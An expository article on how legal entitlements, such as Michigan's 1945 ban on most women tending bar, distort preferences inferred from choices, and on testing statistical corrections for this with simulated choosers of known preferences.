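# Testing corrections for legal entitlements on simulated choosers with known preferences and constraints

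## Preferences, legal entitlements and what a choice shows

Economists have long used people's choices to estimate what they want, and designers of AI systems now do the same. This method goes wrong when the law closes an option to some of those people. If women were barred from a job, for example, the records look the same as if they had not wanted it. Several fields have developed corrections for this kind of error. Researchers can test a correction on simulated choosers, which are computer programs whose preferences and constraints are set by their designer. Because the designer knows the true preferences, he or she can check whether the correction recovers them. Researchers have no such record of real people's preferences, so a correction that works on the programs may not work on people.

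Michigan's old law on bartenders is a fairly clean example. Under an act of 1945, anyone tending bar in a city of 50,000 or more needed a licence, and no woman could have one unless she was "the wife or daughter of the male owner". Valentine Goesaert owned a bar in Dearborn, and her daughter Margaret tended bar there. Neither could get a licence, because the bar had no male owner (New-York Historical Society, *Ruling to Protect Women*). They sued, and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court by six votes to three. *Women at the Bar* (Zier, 2025) describes the case as the first in which women pressed the Court to decide whether sex discrimination violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In its ruling, *Goesaert v. Cleary* (1948), the Court also saw no problem with Michigan still letting women serve liquor as waitresses.

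Suppose someone trains a job-recommendation system on Michigan's employment records from those years. In those records, many women serve drinks at tables and very few tend bar. If the system treats each person's job as a choice from all the jobs in town, it will estimate that women dislike tending bar and stop showing them the vacancies. It would make the same estimate for the two Goesaert women, who went to the Supreme Court to keep doing the work.

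### From a choice to a preference

A *preference* is a ranking of options. Someone prefers bartending to waitressing if she would take the bartending job when both were open to her. An *entitlement* is a legal right, permission or claim that determines which options a person may take and on what terms, such as a bartender's licence or the title to a bar. A person's *choice set* is the set of options open to her when she chooses. A *correction* is a method that estimates people's preferences after allowing for the constraints on their choices. The *naive estimate* treats every choice as if all the options had been open.

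The step from choice to preference goes by the name of revealed preference. Write $C$ for the choice set and $x \succeq y$ for "x is at least as good as y, in this person's own ranking". Then:

$$x \text{ chosen from } C \;\Rightarrow\; x \succeq y \text{ for every } y \in C$$

The rule assumes that people choose what they rank highest, which is contestable but accepted here for now. The problem here is with $C$. A woman in a large Michigan city who has no bar-owning husband or father can work as a waitress or a shop clerk, but the law bars her from bartending. If she becomes a waitress, her choice shows that she ranks waitressing at least as high as clerking. An analyst who believes that her choice set also contained bartending will conclude that she ranks waitressing at least as high as bartending too. That may be true, but her choice doesn't support it, because she would have made the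 same choice even if bartending were what she wanted most. Under this rule, every unsupported conclusion concerns an option that the analyst included in the set but the law had removed. An analyst who leaves out an option that was open loses some information but doesn't infer a false ranking.

People are not perfectly consistent, so most applied work uses a noisy version of the rule. The one most common in machine learning, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out, makes the probability of a choice $c$ grow with its value $U(c)$:

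$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, U(c))$$

Here $\beta$ measures how closely people's choices follow value. When $\beta$ is zero, they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability that they choose the best option approaches one.

A hypothetical example shows how badly a wrong choice set can distort the result. Suppose there are two jobs, bartender and waitress, and every woman values them equally, so half would choose each if both were open. The law makes 4 women in 100 eligible for a bartending licence. Two of those four tend bar, and the other 98 women wait tables. In the formula, the logarithm of the odds of choosing bartending equals $\beta$ times the difference in value between the jobs. The naive estimate, which assumes both jobs are open to every woman, is $\ln(0.02/0.98)$, or about −3.9, but the true figure is zero. The estimate for men with the same tastes and no legal restriction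 would be zero, so the analyst would report a large difference in taste between the sexes where none exists. Collecting more records would not help, because the estimate would converge on −3.9. As the share of eligible women approached zero, the apparent dislike of bartending would grow without limit.

An analyst who knew which women were eligible could look at those four alone, find two in each job, and get the right answer. This crude correction assumes that eligible women have the same tastes as the rest. But the daughters of bar owners grew up around bars and might like the work more than other women do, or their fathers might have pressured them to do it. The problem is worse when nobody recorded who was eligible, because choices alone do not show whether a woman disliked the job or was legally prohibited from taking it.

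### Three ways an entitlement acts

The Michigan law removed an option. Entitlements can also leave an option available but change its cost, or they can change what the person wants. Each case needs a different correction.

Credit is an example of a change in cost. The World Bank's *Women's Economic Opportunity Laws Only Half Enforced Globally* (2026) reports that women can start a business on the same legal terms as men in nearly all economies, while only about half of economies promote equal access to credit. Where lenders may turn women away, starting a business remains in a woman's choice set only if she can pay for it without a loan. If she does not start one, the records look the same whether she was uninterested or could not borrow. The analyst therefore has to treat an option and its terms as one item, so that "open a shop with a bank loan" and "open a shop with my own savings" are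 different options.

John Stuart Mill saw the same problem in nineteenth-century marriage law. He observed, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, that when the law gives a husband everything his wife acquires and compels her to live with him, there is some ground for regarding everything she does as done under coercion. If such a wife turned down paid work, her refusal would be weak evidence of her taste for work, since the wages would have belonged to her husband.

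Terms also depend on what a person can threaten to do instead. A Michigan waitress who could not work behind the bar could not threaten to leave for that job when she asked for a raise. So a law that removes an option for some people can also worsen the terms of the options they keep. A correction that only adds the missing job back to the choice set does not account for this effect.

Finally, the entitlement may change the preference itself. A girl who grows up in a city where no woman tends bar may never form the wish to do it. The naive estimate of what she wants now is then correct, and a correction designed for removed options would credit her with a wish she does not have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that those preferences shift with context and over time. Experiments on ownership test whether merely holding a right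 to something changes how much a person values it. Estimating preferences cannot settle the moral question of whether a preference that the law helped to form should count for less.

One way to tell these cases apart, in principle, is to ask what would happen if the law changed tomorrow. Someone whose option the law had removed would take it up at once. Someone facing bad terms would wait for the loan, and someone whose preferences had formed under the old law would stay where she was, perhaps for good. American bartending offers a rough version of this test. According to VinePair, women were about 21 percent of the country's bartenders in 1971 and 44 percent by the end of that decade, after a court had rejected California's ban. Data USA's *Bartenders* puts the share at 57.7 percent in 2024. It seems much more likely that many women had wanted the jobs all along than that their liking for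 the work soared within ten years, as treating the 1971 figure as a measure of taste would imply. But these are national figures, California was one state, and social attitudes and federal law on sex discrimination were also changing, so the figures don't show how much of the rise came from legal access and how much from new wishes.

### Hale on property and bargains

Bans and licensing rules are easy to spot, but Robert Hale, an economist and lawyer who taught at Columbia, argued that the law underlies far more choices, including nearly every purchase and wage bargain. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, Hale (1923) was answering the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who held that a government that only protected property and enforced contracts would expose people to very little coercion.

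In Hale's account, a government that protects property not only prevents violence but also forces everyone except the owner to leave the thing alone, even if they would use it peacefully. The owner can lift that duty at will, and so can charge for lifting it. For example, a buyer pays five cents for legal permission to eat a particular bag of peanuts. Hale also considers a worker who owns nothing. He has to eat, but the law forbids him to eat food that belongs to somebody else, and in a settled country all food does. He can't grow his own or make goods to sell, because the land and machinery have owners too. So he works for an owner, on terms the owner will accept. Hale writes that the worker does so out of "a desire to escape a more disagreeable alternative" and not from any wish to do the work.

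In Hale's account, workers can also exert pressure by withholding their labour, and customers by withholding their cash. Each person's income depends on how much damage he can threaten by holding back. Hale used "coercion" as a neutral term, as Samuels (1973) stresses in *The Economy as a System of Power and Its Legal Bases*, though Samuels concedes that hardly anyone can read it that way. Hale also held that transferring a factory to public officials or a union would change who controls the legal constraint but not how much of it there is.

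The standard objection to Hale is that the argument proves too much. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski makes this objection in *Are Markets Coercive?*, a summary of an article of the same title published in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics* in 2026. The law also protects people's bodies, so by Hale's logic someone who declines to give up a kidney is coercing the patient who will die without it, which looks absurd. And if every arrangement involves coercion, calling one coercive no longer distinguishes it as deserving criticism. Zwolinski also criticizes the libertarian view that voluntary exchange is free of coercion by definition, because that view cannot explain what is wrong with a monopoly. The article proposes accepting that markets coerce in a descriptive sense and then asking how much it matters in each case, given the alternatives people have, the interests at stake and how widely power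 is spread. By these criteria, coercion is a serious concern in a company town but usually not in a competitive market with a decent safety net.

The reply seems right about moral criticism, but it does much less to weaken what Hale's argument implies for reading choices. Analysts can infer preferences from constrained choices as long as they know the constraints. If a worker accepts a dull job at low pay, an analyst can infer that he ranks it at least as high as the other options property law left him, even if the law constrains every choice anyone makes. It would be a mistake to conclude that he likes dull work. Even the kidney case poses no problem here, because a patient who goes without a transplant has not shown that she did not want one, and saying so does not accuse anyone of coercion.

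If entitlements shape every choice set, as Hale argues, then "what people would choose if the law did not constrain them" has no clear meaning, because some law of property or contract will always be in force. A correction therefore needs a specific alternative. For example, the analyst could estimate what these women would choose if Michigan licensed them on the same terms as men. Estimating what shoppers would take if the law let them leave without paying for the peanuts would be of no interest. The analyst has to judge which entitlements are of interest before any estimation begins.

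### AI systems and the missing answer key

The same problems affect AI systems that learn from behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several families of methods that derive preferences more or less directly from human choices. Inverse reinforcement learning infers goals that would make people's behaviour sensible. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, fits a scoring rule to people's judgements about which of several outputs is better. Many recommender systems treat whatever users engage with as what they find most rewarding. Each method needs some assumption about what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, examines what follows when a robot is wrong about the options a person was choosing from.

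There are still good practical reasons to learn from choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent given only the 13 choices correctly predicted an average of 74 percent of each person's later decisions, compared with 71 percent for an agent given only the written instructions. Two choices were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the instructions. The advantage is small, but choices are easy to collect and many people struggle to put their preferences into words.

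In that experiment, everyone saw both lotteries in every pair and could take either, so the choice set was known. Ellis and Huang also scored the agents against the subjects' later choices, which is reasonable when those choices are equally free. The same score would not be informative for the Michigan records. A system that inferred that women disliked bartending would predict the next year's records very well, because the law would still be in force. Its accuracy would seem to confirm the inference, and the mistake would become apparent only when the law changed.

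Predicting behaviour therefore cannot serve as the check, and real data seldom offer a better one. Even the constraints are hard to establish. According to the World Bank's *Opening the doors*, which draws on 2024 data, women in 59 of 190 economies face barriers to entering certain kinds of job, and about a quarter of the 190 limit women's work in mining. Only 80 had published recent figures on how many women work in mining. Statutes are also an unreliable guide to which jobs are open to women, because both bans and rights may go unenforced. A diligent researcher could still reconstruct much of this, but she could not look up how each woman ranked the jobs that the law kept from her. In a simulation, the designer specifies that ranking before anyone chooses.

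## How a simulated population is built and how a correction is scored

Suppose a designer creates a population in which 60 percent want to enter a licensed trade, and gives licences to half the population by lottery. Winning is unrelated to wanting the trade, so 30 percent of the population both want to enter and hold a licence, and those people enter. An analyst who counts the entrants and knows that half the population holds a licence can apply a very simple correction, dividing 30 percent by 0.5, which in this case recovers exactly the 60 percent that the designer set.

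Larger tests have the same parts: people with preferences, a rule that gives some of them a right, a way of turning both into choices, a correction, and a true figure to compare its result with. The designer sets each part, and some of these decisions largely determine in advance how good the correction will look.

### Preferences, licences and choices

Designers usually write preferences as a utility function, which gives each option a number for each chooser. Talebi (2024), in *Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation*, describes SDCM, a software package that builds choosers in four steps. The program draws each person's traits, such as age and income. It then draws the person's tastes, meaning the weight he or she puts on each feature of an option, and keeps them fixed from one choice to the next. It adds up the value of each option and adds a random amount. Finally, the person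 takes the option with the highest total. Person $n$ therefore gets from option $j$

$$U_{nj} = V_{nj} + \varepsilon_{nj}$$

where $V$ follows from tastes and features and $\varepsilon$ is the random amount. In Talebi's illustration, artificial shoppers choose 12 times between two roses and buying nothing. The roses differ in price and in two environmental attributes, and the shoppers' tastes come from a published experiment with real buyers.

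SDCM's shoppers may buy any rose on offer. To study entitlements, a designer has to add a step that decides which options are open to each person before that person picks. Call the resulting choice set $C_n$. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, as they do in SDCM, the probability that person $n$ takes option $i$ is given by the logit formula:

$$P_n(i) = \frac{e^{V_{ni}}}{\sum_{j \in C_n} e^{V_{nj}}}$$

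This is the noisy choice rule from the previous section, with $\beta$ folded into $V$. The licence affects the choice only through $C_n$, the list of options summed in the denominator. Someone without a licence has only the other job on their list, so they always take it, however large the value of the trade. If the designer sets the value of the other job to zero and that of the trade to $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, 60 percent of licence holders will enter the trade.

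The designer has to say whether the random amount represents tastes that the analyst cannot observe or mistakes. If it represents tastes, 60 percent really do want the trade. If it represents mistakes, the share who enter can differ from the share who want to. For example, if 60 percent of licence holders have a settled wish to enter, and everyone does the opposite of what they want one time in ten, then 58 percent enter and the division gives 58 percent instead of 60.

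Researchers have already written rules for hidden or restricted choice sets, though for other purposes. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) uses populations with five possible sets. In one population, a fifth of the choosers have a single option, and the rest have that option plus one more. School admissions are closer to law, because priority rules decide which schools a student can get into. Some researchers therefore give each student a choice set of the schools her priority score would have got her into, according to the review *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025). *Beyond Truth-Telling* (Fack, Grenet and He, 2019) assumes that each student ends up at her favourite of those schools, which is a weaker assumption than that she ranked all schools honestly on her application.

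*School choice with independent versus consolidated districts* (2020) uses an earlier simulation design. It simulates 100 markets, each with 200 students competing for 190 seats at six schools, and the designers set both the students' utilities and the schools' priorities. Only 69 percent of the submitted lists were consistent with even a weak form of honest ranking, and estimates that assumed honesty were biased. A place in a school queue differs from a licence, but repeated searches of preprint archives and the web found no benchmark made specifically for legal entitlements, so the evidence has to come from related designs like these.

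### When licences go to the people who want them

Few real licences come from a lottery. People usually have to apply, train or pay, and someone with no interest in the trade won't bother. Suppose that 80 percent of those who want the trade hold a licence, and only 20 percent of the rest. Licence holders now make up 56 percent of the population (48 points from the first group and 8 from the second), and 48 percent of the population enter the trade. The same correction divides 48 by 0.56 and returns about 86 percent, though the true figure is still 60 percent.

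The division actually finds the share of *licence holders* who want the trade. Let $w$ be the share of the population who want it, $a$ the share of those people who hold a licence, and $b$ the share of everyone else who do. The correction returns

$$\frac{wa}{wa + (1-w)\,b}$$

which equals $w$ only if $a = b$. If licences went mostly to people with no use for them, with the 80 and the 20 swapped, the correction would return 27 percent.

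Fairness researchers use a very similar formula. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) assumes an undistorted world that nobody can observe and a biased process that turns it into the data people have. In label bias, this process changes some people's recorded outcomes at rates that depend on their true outcome and group. The licensing law distorts a record of who "wants" the trade in the same way, because some people who want it don't enter. In this case, the formula makes the share who enter equal to $a$ times the share who want to. The right divisor is therefore 0.8, the share of would-be entrants with a licence, not 0.56.

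Designers can also vary the strength of the dependence. Talebi suggests using a Gaussian copula to link personal traits that SDCM currently draws independently, and a copula can also link wishes to licences. The designer draws two correlated scores for each person, then counts the top 60 percent on one score as wanting the trade and the top 50 percent on the other as holding a licence. A correlation of zero reproduces the lottery. With a correlation of 0.5, about 38 percent of the population enter and the correction returns 76 percent.

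How closely simulated people's legal entitlements should track their preferences depends on the law. The link might be only modest under a rule based on birth or family, like Michigan's on bar owners' wives and daughters. It is probably strong for a licence that people must apply for, so assigning such licences at random makes the test too easy.

### What the correction gets to use

The designer records whether each simulated person wants the trade, whether she holds a licence and whether she entered. The correction in the example uses each person's entry decision and the total number of licence holders. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2019), a standard guide, lists among its pitfalls the failure to separate information available to the simulator from information available to the estimator. This mistake is easy to make when both are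 parts of the same program.

A fair test gives the correction only information that an analyst could plausibly obtain. In the example, this rules out the figure of 80 percent. With it, the correction would divide by 0.8 and get the right answer, but no licensing board could provide that figure, because nobody keeps a list of people who wanted a trade and never applied. The test might instead supply the number of licences issued, individual licence records, or the date of a rule change that opened the trade to more people without affecting their tastes. It might also supply only the choices, with no information about licences.

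### Naive and oracle estimates

The correction's error of 26 points is hard to judge on its own, so a test should also report a reference point. One is the error of the naive estimate, which here is the share who entered. In the lottery version, the naive estimate is 30 percent, which is 30 points too low, and the correction removes the whole error. In the 80-and-20 version, the naive estimate is 48 percent. It is off by 12 points and the correction is off by 26, so an analyst would have done better not to correct.

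The other reference point is the oracle estimate, which a method produces when the designer gives it the true constraints. It separates errors caused by not knowing the constraints from errors that would remain anyway. In the version with mistakes and a lottery, for example, an oracle also returns 58 percent, so the correction should not be blamed for the missing two points.

The designer has to specify what the oracle learns. If the oracle provides only a complete list of licence holders in the 80-and-20 version, the method can restrict its analysis to them, but 86 percent of them entered, so the estimate is no better. The choices of people without a licence contain no information about their wishes. To reach 60 percent, the oracle must also know how licences relate to wishes. The analyst's main difficulty in this population is therefore learning that relationship, rather than finding out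 who held a licence.

*Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (Guevara, 2026) used both reference points in a simulation of 1,000 people. Each person chose from only 10 of 100 options, and the analyst did not know which 10. The score was the error in the ratio of the weights that people put on two desirable features. The naive estimate, which assumed that all 100 options were open, was off by 32 percent on average over 100 repetitions. The oracle estimate, which used each person's true 10, was off by 0.77 percent. Guevara's correction treated the options that a person had picked on earlier occasions as that person's choice set. With five earlier choices per person, it was off by 4.6 percent, and with 20 it was about as accurate as the oracle. These results depend on an assumption that Guevara later dropped.

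### Scoring the answer

The most direct score is the error in the estimated preference. One simulated sample could be lucky or unlucky, so the designer generates $M$ samples and compares each estimate $\hat\theta_m$ with the true value $\theta$:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\hat\theta_m - \theta) \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\hat\theta_m - \theta)^2}$$

Bias is the average error, in which misses above and below the truth cancel out. The root mean squared error (RMSE) also counts the scatter from sample to sample. A correction can remove bias and still do worse on RMSE if its estimates vary widely between samples, which often happens when it divides by a small number.

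The designer also has to compare the right quantity. In a logit model, doubling all the values and the noise leaves every choice the same, so the data can identify only the ratios between the weights. In one of Guevara's settings, the estimated weight on a feature was 0.185, when the true weight was 0.5. In another, the estimate was much closer, at 0.436. But the ratio of the two features' weights was nearly exact in the first setting and wrong in the second, so scoring the raw weights would have ranked the results in the wrong order.

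A second score is accuracy in predicting choices. As with the Michigan records, it can't expose a mistake while the law stays the same. In the 80-and-20 version, the naive estimate correctly predicts that 48 percent of people will enter next year. The correction gives the same figure, because it predicts that 86 percent of the 56 percent with licences will enter.

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, show how misleading this can be. Their program, the sandbox, splits data treated as unbiased into a training half and a test half, then damages only the training half in a known way, for instance by deleting some of one group's successes. The user trains a model on the damaged half, applies a method meant to make it fairer, and scores the result on the undamaged half. In one demonstration, accuracy on the damaged data suggested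 that the method helped more as the damage grew, but performance on the undamaged data did not improve significantly.

In the entitlement case, the equivalent of the undamaged data is a change in the law. The designer abolishes the licence, lets everyone choose again, and compares the result with the prediction. In the 80-and-20 version, 60 percent now enter the trade, whereas the naive estimate predicted 48 percent and the correction predicted 86 percent. The correction's error is proportionally larger among people who had no licence. They make up 44 of every 100 people, and the correction implies that about 38 of them will enter. Only 12 do, because most people who wanted the trade already had a licence.

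Regret is the value lost by acting on an estimated preference instead of a better-informed one. For example, suppose a careers service must recommend one of the two jobs to everyone, and scores one point for each person who wants the recommended job. In truth, 60 people in 100 want the trade, so recommending it is best. The naive estimate that 48 percent want the trade leads the service to recommend the other job, which only 40 want, so the regret is 20 points per 100 people. The correction's estimate of 86 percent leads the service to recommend the trade, so the regret is zero, even though 86 percent is further than 48 percent from the true figure.

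Suppose instead that the service advises only the people who had no licence under the old law, about 27 percent of whom want the trade. The naive estimate still leads the service to recommend the other job, which is now the right advice. The correction leads it to recommend the trade, which produces a regret of about 45 points per 100 people. So a regret score means little unless the designer says which decision it concerns and whom the decision affects. For a test of entitlement corrections, measuring regret among the people the law kept out seems most sensible, since they are the people a correction is supposed to help.

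Finally, many methods report a range along with their estimate, and the designer can count how often that range contains the truth. A 95 percent interval should contain it in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. With 1,000 people and a lottery, the correction's intervals meet that standard, and a typical one runs from about 54 to 66 percent. In the 80-and-20 version, a typical interval runs from about 80 to 91 percent, and the intervals almost never contain the true value of 60. With 100,000 people, the interval is only about one percentage point wide and still centred on 86. An analyst who saw only the interval would become more confident as the data grew and would see no sign of the error.

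These scores are estimates. With 100 repetitions, a measured coverage of 95 percent has a standard error of about two points, so measured coverages of 92 and 97 percent may reflect the same true coverage. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from one volume of *Statistics in Medicine*. Of the 80 studies for which bias was a relevant measure, 63 reported it, but only 42 of 79 reported how often intervals contained the true value.

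### Changing one assumption at a time

Moving from the lottery to the 80-and-20 rule made licences more common among people who wanted the trade, but it also raised the share of the population with a licence from 50 to 56 percent. To isolate the effect of licences depending on preferences, the designer can hold the licensed share at 50 percent and change only who gets the licences. The true share who want the trade is 60 percent in every row.

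| Licensed, among those who want the trade | Licensed, among everyone else | Share who enter (naive estimate) | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| 60% | 35% | 36% | 72% |
| 70% | 20% | 42% | 84% |
| 80% | 5% | 48% | 96% |

As licences become more concentrated among those who want them, the naive estimate improves and the correction gets worse. They are equally wrong when two-thirds of the people who want the trade hold a licence, where the naive estimate is 40 percent and the corrected estimate is 80 percent. A threshold like this seems more useful to an analyst than a single score, because she may be able to judge which side of it her own case is likely to fall on.

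Guevara's second experiment also changed one assumption. The features of the options, which had stayed the same in the first experiment, now varied each time a person chose, as prices and travel times do in real life. The correction was now off by 13 percent with five earlier choices and by 4.8 percent with 20. It became accurate again only with 40 earlier choices, when three-quarters of the people had picked all 10 of their options at least once. By then the earlier choices revealed nearly the whole choice set, so there was little left to infer.

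Akpinar and colleagues did this more extensively. They began with a mathematical result by Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl about training data with some of a minority group's positive cases deleted. Under certain assumptions, and with unlimited data, a model trained on such data can still recover the best possible decision rule if it is forced to have equal error rates in both groups. Akpinar and colleagues ran their test 50 times with a 20 percent minority and scored the trained model by the share of cases in which it agreed with the best possible rule.

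With every assumption met, the score averaged 0.837 with 300 training examples, 0.942 with 3,000 and 0.982 with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, the uncorrected model still did better when the damage was mild (20 percent or less of the minority's positive cases deleted). So even a correction backed by a proof could do worse than no correction on a dataset of ordinary size, for a fairly simple model with seven parameters.

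Akpinar and colleagues then relaxed the theorem's assumptions, including the requirement that positive cases be equally common in both groups. When the rates were 50 percent in the minority and 80 percent in the majority, the minority's score fell to 0.423, worse than a coin toss. Deleting 99 percent of the minority group, instead of only its positive cases, lowered the minority's score to 0.694. Erasing one of the three features for everyone in the minority gave a score of 0.635, although smaller amounts of missing data did little harm. Akpinar and colleagues treat these figures as leads for further research, not as proof of what would happen elsewhere, partly because the bias they simulated is much simpler than bias in real data.

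Varying one assumption at a time can also hide problems that appear only in combination. In the licensed trade, a designer who starts from the lottery and only makes licences scarcer will see no problem, because the corrected estimate is 60 percent whether half the population holds a licence or a tenth does. But when the correlation between wishes and licences is 0.5, the same change in scarcity raises the corrected estimate from 76 percent to about 90 percent. For this reason, Morris and colleagues generally prefer designs that try every combination of the factors. Where that takes too much computing time, they suggest using the one-at-a-time results to predict the result of an untried combination, then running that combination to check the prediction.

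### Testing a correction on its own assumptions

The lottery version of the example has a more basic flaw as a test. The correction assumes that licences are unrelated to wishes, and the designer generated data in which they are unrelated, so the correction could hardly have failed. Researchers who reconstruct objects from indirect measurements, such as scattered waves, call this the inverse crime. Wirgin (2018), in *The inverse crime*, defines it as using the same, or very nearly the same, theory to create artificial data and then to interpret them.

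Such a test is still useful, because a program that fails it probably contains an error. For this reason, *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a survey of methods for imaging the inside of a body from electrical measurements, calls it a natural first test. If the division had returned 55 percent in a very large lottery population, the designer should have looked for a bug. For later tests, the survey recommends generating the data with an independent model.

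It is less clear how independent that model has to be. Wirgin cites earlier advice that the two models should have "no connection", and asks what that could mean and whether such tests are always trivial. For entitlements, the two can't be completely unconnected, since a population without wishes and licences would leave nothing to correct. But a small difference may not be enough. *AdjointFlow* (2026), a paper on a scientific imaging method, reports a check on test data from less precise solvers than the one that produced the training data, which changed the measurements by up to 10 percent. This guards against a method that exploits the quirks of one solver, but the underlying physics is the same. The equivalent for the licensed trade would be a lottery with slightly different odds, and the correction would pass again. A serious test has to change the assumption that the correction depends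 on most, for example by having simulated people decide whether a licence is worth applying for.

A correction that works on simulated data built to suit it can fail on real data. In *FairSelect*, a toolkit for comparing fairness methods in medical prediction, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) implemented 12 methods and built artificial patient datasets, each containing the kind of bias that a particular method is meant to correct. For instance, one dataset had very few patients from some groups, to suit a method that creates additional examples of rare cases. On these datasets, single methods reduced the gap in error rates between groups by an average of 0.0175, on a scale from 0 to 1, and combinations of methods reduced it by 0.0331. The researchers then applied the methods to predicting strokes from the records of 11,160 real patients with an irregular heartbeat. Only 22.3 percent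 of the runs with a single method reduced the gap, and on average it grew by 0.072.

The patients and the prediction task also differed, so matching the bias to the method may not explain the whole contrast. Souligne and colleagues present the artificial datasets as a check that each method does what its inventors intended, and the matching makes sense for that purpose. But the favourable results are weak evidence of how a method will perform against a bias that wasn't chosen to suit it.

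Researchers who invent a correction usually design its test as well, so they have an interest in the outcome. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) warns that researchers can make almost any method look superior by reporting only the conditions in which it performs best. One safeguard is to fix the design in advance, and *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* provides a template for doing so. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, go further and propose that different people should build the artificial populations and develop the methods. Researchers would then test every new method on all the existing populations and retest all the existing methods on every new population.

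They also suggest sorting results by what an analyst can observe in her own case. She could look up how many licences a board has issued and how many people work in the trade, and pick out the simulated populations that match. No register records how licences relate to people's wishes, so she would need to check the correction under several versions of that relationship, including ones where it does badly.

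## Corrections when the analyst cannot see which options were open

In the licensed trade, the analyst knew how many people held a licence, but analysts often know less than that. Employment records, for example, may list the job each woman took but not the jobs the law would have let her take. Most of the available corrections come from economists who study shopping. They have much the same problem, because a receipt does not list what was on the shelf.

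*A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2020) measures the error that results when the analyst ignores differences in which options people had. In its simulations, 1,000 people each chose ten times from up to five options. When a tenth of the people were missing one option at random, the naive estimate of how much people valued an option's main feature was off by 11 percent. When 30 percent were missing three options, it was off by 57 percent. Laws don't remove options at random, though, and a ban matters most to the people who wanted what it prohibits. When a tenth of the simulated people lost their favourite option instead, the error was 17 to 37 percent, and larger when the favourite was much better than the runner-up.

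A more flexible model, which let the value of the feature vary from person to person, did not fix this. In the runs that removed favourites, its estimate of the average value was about right, but it also estimated large differences in taste between people, although the designers had given everyone the same taste. As in the Michigan error, differences in access appeared as differences in what people want.

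### Adding up over the possible choice sets

The most common correction splits each choice into two stages. A person first receives a choice set and then picks from it. Since the analyst can't see the set, she averages over every set the person might have had. Crawford and colleagues trace the formula to Charles Manski (1977):

$$P(i) = \sum_{C \ni i} P(i \mid C)\, Q(C)$$

Here $Q(C)$ is the probability that a chooser has choice set $C$, and $P(i \mid C)$ is the probability that she picks option $i$ from that set. $P(i \mid C)$ usually follows the logit formula. The sum covers only sets that contain $i$, because she can't pick an option she doesn't have.

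In the licensed trade there are only two possible option sets, one with the trade and one without. If a share $q$ of people hold a licence and a share $p$ of licence holders enter, the formula reduces to $P(\text{enter}) = p\,q$. The division in the earlier example solves this equation for $p$. An analyst who doesn't know $q$ can't do that. If 48 percent of people enter, half might hold a licence and 96 percent of them want to enter, or 80 percent might hold one and 60 percent of them want to enter, or everyone might hold one and 48 percent want to enter. All three possibilities fit the records exactly.

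The analyst therefore needs data besides the choices themselves. The literature review in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) describes studies that learned about choice sets directly, from periodic inventories of vending machines or surveys of which brands people had heard of. Other studies relied on a choice-set shifter, which changes the options open to people without changing what they want. One study of computer purchases assumed that advertising made people aware of a model without making them like it more. For a legal entitlement, the natural candidates are a register of licences and the date of a rule change.

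Another method does without such data by using asymmetries in how demand responds to prices. In a standard model where everyone has every option, a change in the price of A affects demand for B as much as the same change in B's price affects demand for A. Missing options can break this symmetry, and the size of the break indicates how often options are missing. But as Barseghyan and colleagues describe it, this method needs each option to have some feature, such as price, that also affects whether the option is in the chooser's set. That is plausible for shoppers, who may overlook an expensive product, but it seems much less plausible for a ban, since higher pay for bartending would not have made any more women eligible for a Michigan licence.

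The number of possible sets is a practical obstacle. With $J$ options there are $2^J - 1$ non-empty sets, so 5 options give 31 sets, 10 give 1,023 and 20 give more than a million. Michelle Goeree's computer study covered more than 2,100 products. She made the sum manageable by assuming that each product enters a person's set independently of the others, and by averaging over a random sample of sets instead of all of them.

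Legal entitlements are in some ways easier to handle, because a statute often determines which choice sets are possible, and an analyst who has read it can leave most sets out of the sum. If a single permit opens 20 trades and nothing else restricts them, she has two sets to consider. The independence assumption would be poor here, because the 20 trades open and close together. Goeree's formula also gives every combination of products at least a small chance of being someone's choice set, and Crawford and colleagues warn that this biases the estimates when some combinations are impossible. Where the law rules combinations out, the analyst should set their probability to zero.

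A more serious difficulty is that applications of the formula nearly always assume that a person's choice set does not depend on the unrecorded part of her tastes. Crawford and colleagues call this assumption "ubiquitous in empirical work" and make it themselves. It is false under the 80-and-20 rule, which is why the division gave the wrong result there. In principle the analyst can let $Q$ depend on tastes, but then she has to specify how, and she can learn little about that from the choices.

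So adding up over choice sets suits entitlements that the state counts and hands out for reasons unrelated to taste, such as permits allotted by lottery or date of birth. In those settings it has an advantage over the alternatives because it estimates access and preferences together, so the analyst can change $Q$ and predict what people would do under a different law.

### Using only the options a person is known to have had

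An analyst can also leave the hidden set alone and work with the part of it she is sure about. In the logit model, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available:

$$\frac{P(a \mid C)}{P(b \mid C)} = e^{V_a - V_b} \quad \text{for any } C \text{ containing both } a \text{ and } b$$

If the analyst knows that a person could have taken either $a$ or $b$, she can learn from the choice between them without knowing whether $c$ was also open. Daniel McFadden showed in 1978 how to estimate preferences from part of a choice set in this way, though he was considering sets that were known but inconveniently large.

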